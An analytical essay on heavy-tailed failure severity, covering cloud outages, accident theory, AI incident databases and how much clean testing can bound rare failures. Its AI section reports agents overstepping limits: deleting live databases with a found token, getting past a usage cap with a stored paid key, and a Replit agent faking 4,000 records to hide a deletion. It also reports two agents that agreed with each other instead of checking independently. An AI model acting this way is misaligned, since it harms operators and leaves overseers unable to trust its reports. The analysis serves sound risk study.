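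Insurance analysts at CyberCube put insured losses from the AWS outage at $38 million to $581 million. Parametrix estimated direct losses to US companies at $500 million to $650 million, roughly a tenth of its CrowdStrike figure, though its two estimates cover different groups of companies. One likely reason for the gap is that most AWS customers' systems began working again when AWS did, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair theirs by hand.

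Backup systems can share a cause of failure too. On 19 October 2026, a Google data centre in London had four possible sources of power: two feeds from its main supplier, diesel generators, and a standby supplier. Surfing Complexity reconstructs how three of them became unavailable. Engineers had opened the circuit breaker on one feed for maintenance five days earlier. A cable fault then cut the other. Two controllers should have started the generators, but both used the same logic, which checked only for voltage. The line behind the open breaker still had voltage, so neither controller started the generators.

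The batteries began to run out seven minutes after the cable fault. Engineers tried to switch to the generators remotely, but the controllers rejected the command for the same reason. Google's systems moved work to neighbouring data centres, which then ran short of capacity. Power returned 54 minutes after the outage began, once engineers connected the standby supplier. Adding a third controller with the same logic would not have helped. The same risk arises when many businesses build their AI products on one model.

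### Harm that multiplies

Some failures become large without spreading or recurring, because several ordinary factors multiply together. The loss from a data breach depends on how many databases the thief can reach, how many records each one holds, and how much each record costs the victim. If all three are ten times their usual values, the loss is a thousand times its usual size.

Suppose the severity X is a starting value x₀ multiplied by n independent factors:

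X = x₀ × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln X = ln x₀ + ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln Fₙ.

If the size of a failure, X, is the product of many independent positive factors, then log X is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, that sum is approximately normal if the logarithms have finite variance and no few of them dominate, so X is approximately lognormal. X can therefore have a heavy tail even if none of the factors does.

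For example, ten factors might each be equally likely to double or halve the loss. The median loss is then the starting value, but the mean is 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, times that value. One loss in 1,024 is 1,024 times the starting value. The standard deviation of the logarithm is √10 × ln 2, or 2.2, close to the 2.4 that fits Cyentia's cyber losses. So a process this simple could produce a spread about as wide as the one in real data, although this doesn't show that it did.

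The lognormal only approximates this process, and it is inaccurate for the most extreme losses. No loss in the example can exceed 1,024 times the starting value, but under the matching lognormal, a loss above 2,000 times that value has a probability of about 1 in 3,800. The approximation also assumes a fixed number of factors. If the harm instead keeps multiplying until a random stopping time, its distribution can have a Pareto tail, as with the spreading database fault in the first section.

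Several factors made the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax so large. Attackers entered through a flaw that already had a fix. They found unencrypted passwords that opened 48 databases unrelated to the system they had entered. An expired security certificate had disabled the equipment that inspected network traffic, so nobody noticed them for 76 days. They took data on about 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle the resulting cases. If the passwords had opened only one database, or the inspection equipment had been working, the intrusion might have been minor.

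Such factors are rarely independent. A company that neglects updates may also neglect passwords and monitoring. When large factors tend to occur together, the variance of their sum is greater, so the losses vary more widely than in the simple calculation.

### Are large failures unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can understand it. Perrow developed the argument from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread what was happening inside the reactor. He warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

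The physician Richard Cook shared the premise but put more trust in operators. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), he wrote that complex systems always contain hidden faults and run in a partly broken state, and that a catastrophe requires several faults to combine. People keep these systems working by constantly adjusting to the faults. The London data centre fits this description. It ran safely for five days with one feed disconnected, and engineers restored power by hand after the automatic system failed.

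Cook's claim that a catastrophe needs several faults is hard to disprove, because an analyst can always find more contributing conditions. Hochstein's list of conditions for the Google outage, for example, includes the routine test that revealed the need for maintenance. Perrow's claim is also hard to test, since a long period without an accident may only mean that one has not happened yet. Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s argued that training and a habit of reporting errors could keep tightly coupled systems safe. The 2026 ground stop partly supports both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers. A fault at one site disrupted most of the country's control centres, but officials kept aircraft on the ground, which made the failure expensive rather than deadly.

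Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) proposed self-organised criticality to explain why so many systems seem to be close to the point where λ is 1. In their model of a sandpile, grains fall one at a time, and the pile steepens until a new grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size. Avalanches flatten the slope and new grains rebuild it, so the pile stays near the critical point without anyone adjusting it.

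Benjamin Carreras, Dobson and colleagues applied this idea to power grids. Rising demand uses up a grid's spare capacity until blackouts prompt the owners to add capacity, and then demand rises again. If they are right, new capacity reduces blackouts only temporarily. In their simulations, some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent, because the grid then ran closer to its limits.

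Jean Carlson and John Doyle (1999) offered a competing explanation, which they called highly optimised tolerance. They argued that heavy tails come from deliberate design. Suppose shock i has probability pᵢ, and spending rᵢ on protection against it reduces the loss it causes to 1/rᵢ. An operator with a fixed budget chooses the amounts that minimise the expected loss,

p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + … + pₙ/rₙ.

At the best allocation, moving a dollar from one shock to another brings no gain, so pᵢ/rᵢ² is the same for every shock. Spending on each shock is then proportional to √pᵢ, and the loss when it occurs is proportional to 1/√pᵢ. A shock that is 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the spending and does ten times the damage when it occurs.

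This allocation makes sense only if the probabilities are right. Suppose one shock comes every year and does $1 million of damage, and another comes once a century and does $10 million. The rare one costs an average of $100,000 a year. If it starts to come every year, it costs $10 million a year, ten times as much as the shock the operator worried about most. Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as robust to the shocks their designers expected but fragile to others.

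The two theories differ on what starts a large failure. In a sandpile, the grain that sets off a huge avalanche is no different from the others. In Carlson and Doyle's model, large losses come from shocks that designers thought rare or did not consider. The evidence is mixed. At the utility whose outages Ahmad and Dobson split by cause, outages caused by weather had a far heavier tail than the rest, which fits Carlson and Doyle's model better. But storms also break many lines directly, which can be explained without either theory. The trigger at El Dorado was a routine job that had gone well dozens of times, which fits the sandpile theory, but the faulty fibre line made this installation different from the others.

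### Do more reliable systems fail in stranger ways?

Hochstein conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most major incidents will involve either a person trying to fix a minor problem or the unexpected behaviour of something meant to improve reliability. He reasons that engineers respond to each incident by adding safeguards, which remove a known way to fail but make the system more complex and create new ways to fail. After the September outage, GitHub planned new rate limits, more monitoring, shorter timeouts and a divided database. Hochstein approves of all these changes but expects them to contribute to future incidents.

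In several of the incidents above, a safeguard seems to have contributed to the failure. The AWS outage began in a program that ran in several copies for safety, and GitHub's retries exist to hide brief faults from users. Bedford told Congress that the flood on the flight network started on a backup copper line. In the same week, Workday's disaster recovery site wrote to live databases by mistake, according to Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*.

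But the categories are loose enough to include almost any major incident. Hochstein counts the Google outage as a case of someone fixing a minor incident, though he admits the maintenance doesn't quite match his description. Large systems are full of backups, monitors and retries, so most major incidents would involve at least one of them even if these features didn't make failures more likely. If engineers make some manual change on 60% of days, about 60% of major incidents will happen on such days by chance.

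Reliable systems could also seem to fail more strangely even if no new kind of failure appears. Suppose a service has 95 familiar incidents a year and five strange ones. If its engineers prevent 90 of the familiar ones, the strange share rises from 5% to 50%, although there are still only five strange incidents. That would be enough to support the weaker claim that a reliable system's failures are mostly unfamiliar. Hochstein's explanation also implies that safeguards cause failures of their own. Testing this would require counting strange incidents per year of operation before and after engineers add the safeguards.

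In a fair test, reviewers would classify incidents using definitions fixed in advance, without knowing how severe each incident was or how reliable the system had been. They would need minor incidents as well as major ones, to see whether safeguards and repairs appear more often in the major ones. They would also need records of ordinary days, to see how often engineers make repairs that cause no trouble. The reviewers would need about 90 major incidents from highly reliable systems and another 90 from less reliable ones to distinguish a share of 70% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards.

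Public reports are a poor source for such a study. Hochstein listed nine prominent outages from the week of the ground stop but could find no details of how the ones at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott happened. Companies may also publish more about strange failures than about ordinary ones, which would make the conjecture look true even if it were false. The best evidence would come from the complete internal records of a few large operators.

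## What do incidents involving AI systems show so far?

Public records of AI incidents can't yet show whether their severity has a heavy tail, because their compilers mostly collect news stories and rate harm in ordered levels instead of money. A few well-documented cases, most with no known cost, do show how an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little supervision, can cause serious damage.

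### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other reports that volunteers submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor based on news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count from either source combines how often people report incidents, how widely AI is used, and how often each use does harm. A count can double because journalists became more interested, or because twice as many people used the same system. News-based databases are also more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or diffuse harm.

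A single entry in the AI Incident Database may describe one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. The search found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of conversations rose much more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests. Nearly all of the estimate presumably comes from the other three, which summarise many cases, so the total depends on rough guesses about a few entries.

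Many failures never reach the news. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, the user johanstivenrengifo describes asking an AI agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and a disk holding about 400 megabytes of backups. A post like this enters an incident database only if a journalist or a volunteer notices it.

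Reporting laws do little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers of advanced models and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI. A small company whose coding agent deletes its database would probably not have to report the deletion under any of these laws.

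### Concentration in 1,498 incidents

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds severity ratings to reports from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026. The largest group, 567 incidents, involves malicious actors. The 314 incidents that involve failures or limitations of an AI system itself matter most to an operator deciding whether to deploy one.

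Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Every kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident's description. Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 and measured how unevenly those counts spread across the levels. They used a version of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality:

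R = (1/(2dn²)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² ).

Here n is the number of levels (five), d is the number of ratings (three), aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i on rating s, and āₛ is the average number per level. R would be 0 if every level had the same number of incidents, and 0.462 if every incident had the same level on all three ratings.

Environmental harm has the highest index value, 0.461, followed by infrastructure at 0.459. These figures mean that nearly all incidents have the same low rating for environmental harm, not that a few incidents do most of it. The index would be just as high if those incidents had the top rating instead, because the formula ignores the order of the levels. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value doesn't indicate greater severity, but they suggest that it may help identify harms that deserve closer attention. That suggestion is hard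 to justify because the index is highest for the harm that incidents involve least.

The other measure, AIH, does use the order of the levels and rises as more incidents receive high ratings. It produces almost the opposite ranking. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest at 0.359 and environmental harm lowest at 0.250. AIH shows which harms tend to receive high ratings, but not what share of total harm the worst incidents cause.

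### Why severity levels cannot give a tail index

To calculate the worst incidents' share of total harm, an analyst has to decide how much worse each rating is than the one below. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. Suppose the other 322 are all rated 2. If the ratings stand for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of harm, the ten worst incidents account for 2.7% of the total. If each rating stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, they account for 96%.

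The tail index can't be estimated from ordered levels either, because the estimate requires the ratios between losses, and ordered levels have no meaningful ratios. Squaring every loss would halve the tail index without changing the order of the incidents, so the same ranking is compatible with any tail index. The top level also hides the differences that matter most, since a $20 million loss and a $6 billion loss could both receive a 5.

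Setting the boundaries between levels in dollars would solve much of this. If level 4 began at $10 million and level 5 at $100 million, and 100 incidents reached at least level 4 and ten of those reached level 5, the tail index over that range would be log₁₀(100/10), or 1. But the index would still describe only public incidents, whose tail can look heavier than the tail for all incidents.

### A deleted database and its backups

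The best-documented case is that of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a task in a test environment at the time. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one command to Railway, which hosted the data, removed both the database and its attached backups.

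The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make clear which kind to choose. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a program that sent the same command deleted the data immediately, with no way to undo it.

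Railway knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, an employee told another customer that deletions by command were immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish whether a person or an agent sent the deletion command. Railway added the 48-hour delay to commands only after the PocketOS case, which happened 11 days later.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental companies temporarily lost three months of bookings. Railway recovered PocketOS's data two days later, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has published the cost of the outage. If the data had been lost permanently, the same error might have ended the company, so the severity depended mostly on a recovery that neither the agent nor Crane controlled.

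### A television season that AI may not have deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start the next month. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, destroying hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

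*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* includes both the allegation and TV4's denial. TV4 can examine the evidence more directly than the newspaper's readers can, but it also has a reputation to protect. Until somebody publishes the server's logs, an analyst shouldn't count this as an established AI incident.

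The edit had a backup, but the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the launch to 2027. The agent's alleged permission to delete files on the server would explain how the loss began, but a working backup would have kept the loss small whoever deleted the edit.

### A $50,000 bill in an hour

An accounting agent at a large financial company made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour while trying to correct one record. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant, which did not name the company. The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in a ledger, and it could read and change the company's billing databases. The tool it used to format the record failed on a corrupted empty value, and the agent kept retrying the correction.

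The requests cost about $50,000, or roughly $830 a minute, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. Churchill reports no refund or other recovery. Nobody had set a spending limit that would stop the agent. A limit of $1,000 would have stopped it after about 300 requests, within about a minute. It might not have protected the live transactions, because the agent had permission to change the databases. The cost of that disruption is unknown and may be larger than the bill.

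Smaller versions of this failure may be common. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes a coding agent that reached its subscription's usage limit and wrote a program to continue through a paid service, using a key stored in the same folder. It spent $453 in a day because the user had no limit on spending through that service. The $50,000 bill is 110 times as large, but two bills are too few to estimate how many fall between them.

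### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies them as North Korean. The theft may be the largest loss that is plausibly AI-related, but it is unclear how much AI contributed.

*Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026) describes months of preparation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools as parts of the attack. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) reports that an employee's compromised computer and the AI tool allegedly made the theft possible. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the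 only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

An analyst would include the full $6.34 billion when counting every loss in which an AI system played a part, but none of it when counting only losses that an AI system caused without an attacker. A third approach is to estimate how much the tool improved the hackers' chances. If, for example, it raised their chance of success from 80% to 100%, a fifth of the loss, about $1.3 billion, is due to the tool. This approach is the best way for the operator to judge how much risk the tool added, but nobody knows the true probabilities.

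Whether a single loss is counted as AI-related can affect the results more than all the other losses in a record. If a database holds 1,000 other AI-related losses averaging $1 million, adding the Binance theft raises the total from $1 billion to $7.3 billion, of which the theft is 86%. If 20 of the other losses exceed $10 million and give a tail index of 1.5, adding the theft lowers the index to 1.06 and raises the estimated mean of losses above $10 million from $30 million to about $170 million.

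The size of the loss also depends on whose loss is counted. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot. Binance may have used its own money to replace what the hackers took, rather than recovering it. If so, its customers are short by at most 2% of the affected assets, or about $127 million, while the company and its owners bear billions in losses.

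### What could make AI failures more severe

The nine-second deletion and the 15,000 requests both show that agents work faster than people can supervise them. But Railway would have carried out the deletion command just as quickly for a person, so the agent's speed mattered less there than the lack of a delay before deletion. Speed matters more when damage accumulates until somebody notices. If a runaway agent costs $830 a minute and the time until someone stops it is exponentially distributed, the losses are too. A faster agent then makes every loss larger without creating a heavy tail.

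If the damage multiplies instead, speed does change the tail. In the earlier example of corrupted data that spread between databases, the tail index was 1.15. If an agent made the damage double every 10 minutes instead of every 20 and engineers got no faster, the index would fall to 0.58 and the mean loss would become infinite. None of the agent cases above involved damage that multiplied, so this effect is still theoretical.

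The cases give stronger evidence about permissions. PocketOS's agent could reach everything in the account, and the accounting agent could change live billing data, though both tasks required much less access. The most damage an agent can do depends on what its permissions let it reach, even if its usual work is trivial. Careless permissions are an old problem with ordinary software, but a conventional script runs only the commands a programmer wrote, whereas an agent can find a token and use it for a purpose nobody intended.

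Abdelwahab argues that agents also judge danger badly. He says a person knows that a live database matters more than a test copy and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent often carries on and may make things worse. The accounting agent fits this description. But Railway has an interest in this argument, because it draws attention away from a command that could not be undone. People also delete live databases by mistake, and a fair comparison would require the error rates of people and agents with the same permissions.

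Using one model in many places could produce common-mode failures, in which a single fault makes many systems fail together. Such failures don't require AI, as the flight-network failure of November 2026 shows. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They also describe an agent that broke into Lilli, an internal AI system at the consulting firm McKinsey with more than 40,000 users. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions that governed Lilli's answers. An attacker with that access could have misled thousands of consultants at once, so the incident demonstrates a shared weakness, though not a loss on that scale.

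Some AI errors look like success, so people may take longer to find them. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions to make no changes, then created about 4,000 fake records to cover the loss. They also cite a study in which two agents correctly recognised a scam but agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the safety of the system they oversaw. People usually notice a missing database within minutes, but plausible false records could affect decisions for months. Public incident databases probably undercount these errors, because people can't report an error they haven't noticed.

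### Fewer incidents for each use

The best evidence against a growing danger is that AI use seems to be rising much faster than AI incidents. Trout and colleagues built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic. They built a second index, of usage, from numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending. By 2025, incidents had risen to 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

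Trout and colleagues recalculated the result leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. With one source removed, it ended at between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. They still consider the evidence too weak for firm conclusions because it covers only three yearly points, some 2023 data are missing, and the incident index combines actual harm with attempts that the companies blocked. The apparent improvement could also partly reflect companies keeping more of their failures private.

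The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison may understate the fall in the actual rate of misuse, because a company that searches harder for misuse finds more of it.

Insurance claims also give little sign of a surge. The broker Willis found in 2026 that AI was not yet a stand-alone driver of cyber claims. Claims are useful evidence because they involve actual losses, whereas news stories may not. But a claim for fraud or ransomware may not record that the attacker used AI, and an incident with no attacker, like the accounting agent's bill, may never become a cyber claim. The finding is better evidence about AI's role in familiar cyber losses than about new ways agents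 can fail.

### Larger possible losses

Trout and colleagues argue that the largest loss from a single incident is rising even as incidents per use become rarer. Their early example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. By 2025, Google faced a lawsuit over statements its AI search feature made up about Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. The statements allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the current wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

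This sequence is suggestive, but Trout and colleagues chose the examples, and courts have yet to decide many of the claims. Record losses also rise when incidents become more common, even if the distribution of severity stays the same. With a tail index of 1.2, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss about three times as large. The increase from an airline refund to tens of millions of dollars is far more than threefold, but the cases involve different products and different kinds of harm. A better test would compare the share of incidents above a fixed amount, such as $1 million, for the same kind of system in successive years.

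The main argument for expecting larger losses in future is that AI systems are becoming more capable. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without help is doubling about every four months, and that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. They cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A more capable agent can do more damage with the same permissions, and operators are likely to grant broader permissions to agents that usually succeed. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the largest risks. Several of them work for insurers or a company that underwrites AI risks, so they would benefit from greater demand for AI insurance.

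Incident rates can fall while maximum losses rise. If incidents per use fall by 80%, the expected loss per use falls too, unless the average loss per incident grows at least fivefold. With a thin tail, that would require ordinary incidents to become much worse. With a Pareto tail and an index of 0.75, raising the maximum loss from 100 to 100,000 times the smallest loss in the tail multiplies the mean by about 7.5, even if ordinary incidents are no more severe than before. The expected loss per use would then rise by half, but an operator with a short record would probably see only the fall in incidents.

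## How much clean testing is needed to bound a rare failure?

If an AI system's history is too short to reveal its rare failures, the operator can run tests before release. If every test succeeds, the operator can calculate the highest failure rate still plausible. That rate is often too high to be reassuring, and the calculation rests on assumptions that tend not to hold for AI systems.

### The rule of three

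Suppose each run of a system fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

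Three million clean tests therefore bound the rate at one in a million. If people use the system a billion times a day, that bound allows a thousand failures a day. After n clean tests, the bound allows an average of 3N/n failures over N uses, so an operator who wants at most one expected failure needs three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. For a year at a billion uses a day, that is about 1.1 trillion tests.

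A system must fail much less often than the bound allows to be likely to pass. One that fails once in a million runs has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance. After a single failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs 4.7 million trials in total to support the original bound of one in a million.

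### Aircraft software

Aviation has long had reliability targets that no test can confirm. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. By the rule of three, all those copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the computer meets the target.

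A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so their combined risk is higher.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failure. The chance of lasting another t hours is therefore 50%, so an observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must first see a billion. Unlike the rule of three, this calculation treats the failure rate as uncertain, but both give a 95% upper bound of 3/t on that rate.

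Testers normally repair the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli checked whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system in which increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testing reveals the frequent faults first, and those that remain appear more and more rarely.

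Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs much more slowly than testers can check them. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, they can expect to see a failure at the target rate within 16 months. An AI model that approves one large payment a day might qualify, but a chatbot with a billion daily uses would not.

Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. But they argue that the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the checking program detects every failure. If it detects only one failure in ten, three million clean results provide only as much evidence as 300,000 from a program that detects them all. They also argue that the limit depends on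 the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, and they reject the fixed limits that others attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Driverless cars

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to that rate and found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), no known fleet was that large at the time.

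Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, causing about 96 deaths, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for them.

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets. That is about three crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be chance. But the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't provide the test that Kalra and Paddock described. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, too few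 to measure even a large improvement precisely. The total also combines miles from different software releases, each of which Waymo approves separately.

### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three doesn't use anything an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it as results arrive. But few assessors can justify a full set of starting probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on those probabilities.

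Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". They then find the starting probabilities that agree with this statement but give the most pessimistic result. For a clean record, the worst case puts a probability of θ, the assessor's prior confidence, on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, the rate the assessor hopes to rule out. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

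θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate. They report the mileages for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other two mileages.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death needed to show they are at least as safe |
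|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost the same test distance as under the rule of three. One who starts with 95% confidence needs no testing, because they have already assumed more than the test could show. The method therefore justifies less testing only if the prior confidence is sound.

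Confidence that a development method will produce a product that meets the target is hard to earn. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the method and all n earlier products have met the target, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and each of those products must have run long enough to show that it met the target. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) writes that the expensive analyses used to declare accidents improbable enough to permit operation are "so often wrong".

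A single failure also removes most of the benefit. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence and wants to show a death rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles. The formula requires 186 million miles without a death, but Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion if there is one death. In the worst case after a death, cars that meet the goal have almost no chance of killing anyone, so the death is strong evidence that these cars don't meet it.

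The most credible source of prior confidence is a simple safety mechanism outside the AI model. Engineers can verify a small program that stops a car, which nobody can do for a large neural network. A delay on deletions, like Railway's, is similarly easy to check.

### Assumptions that fail for AI systems

The rule of three assumes that test results are independent, but AI tests often share material. Suppose a developer makes three million prompts by writing 1,000 variations on each of 3,000 templates. If all variations on a template succeed or fail together, the developer has run only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

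When test results may be correlated, a longer clean record can reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Clean tests raise the assessor's confidence at first. But even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests, so a record that clean begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record does, because they show that the tests can detect failures.

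This decline doesn't occur if the software might have no faults at all, but doubt about independence still limits what an assessor can claim. If the assessor is 70% sure that the software is faultless and sees a 10% chance that its failures come in clusters, Salako and Zhao's formula caps the justified confidence at about 87.5%, no matter how many clean tests follow.

The mix of test inputs must also match the mix of real ones. Suppose 1% of real requests are long tasks that the tests left out, and the system fails on one in a thousand of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the bound from three million clean tests. Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that make the system fail. If an attacker finds a prompt that always causes the failure, the failure rate depends on how often people send that prompt, which testers can't predict from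 a sample of ordinary requests.

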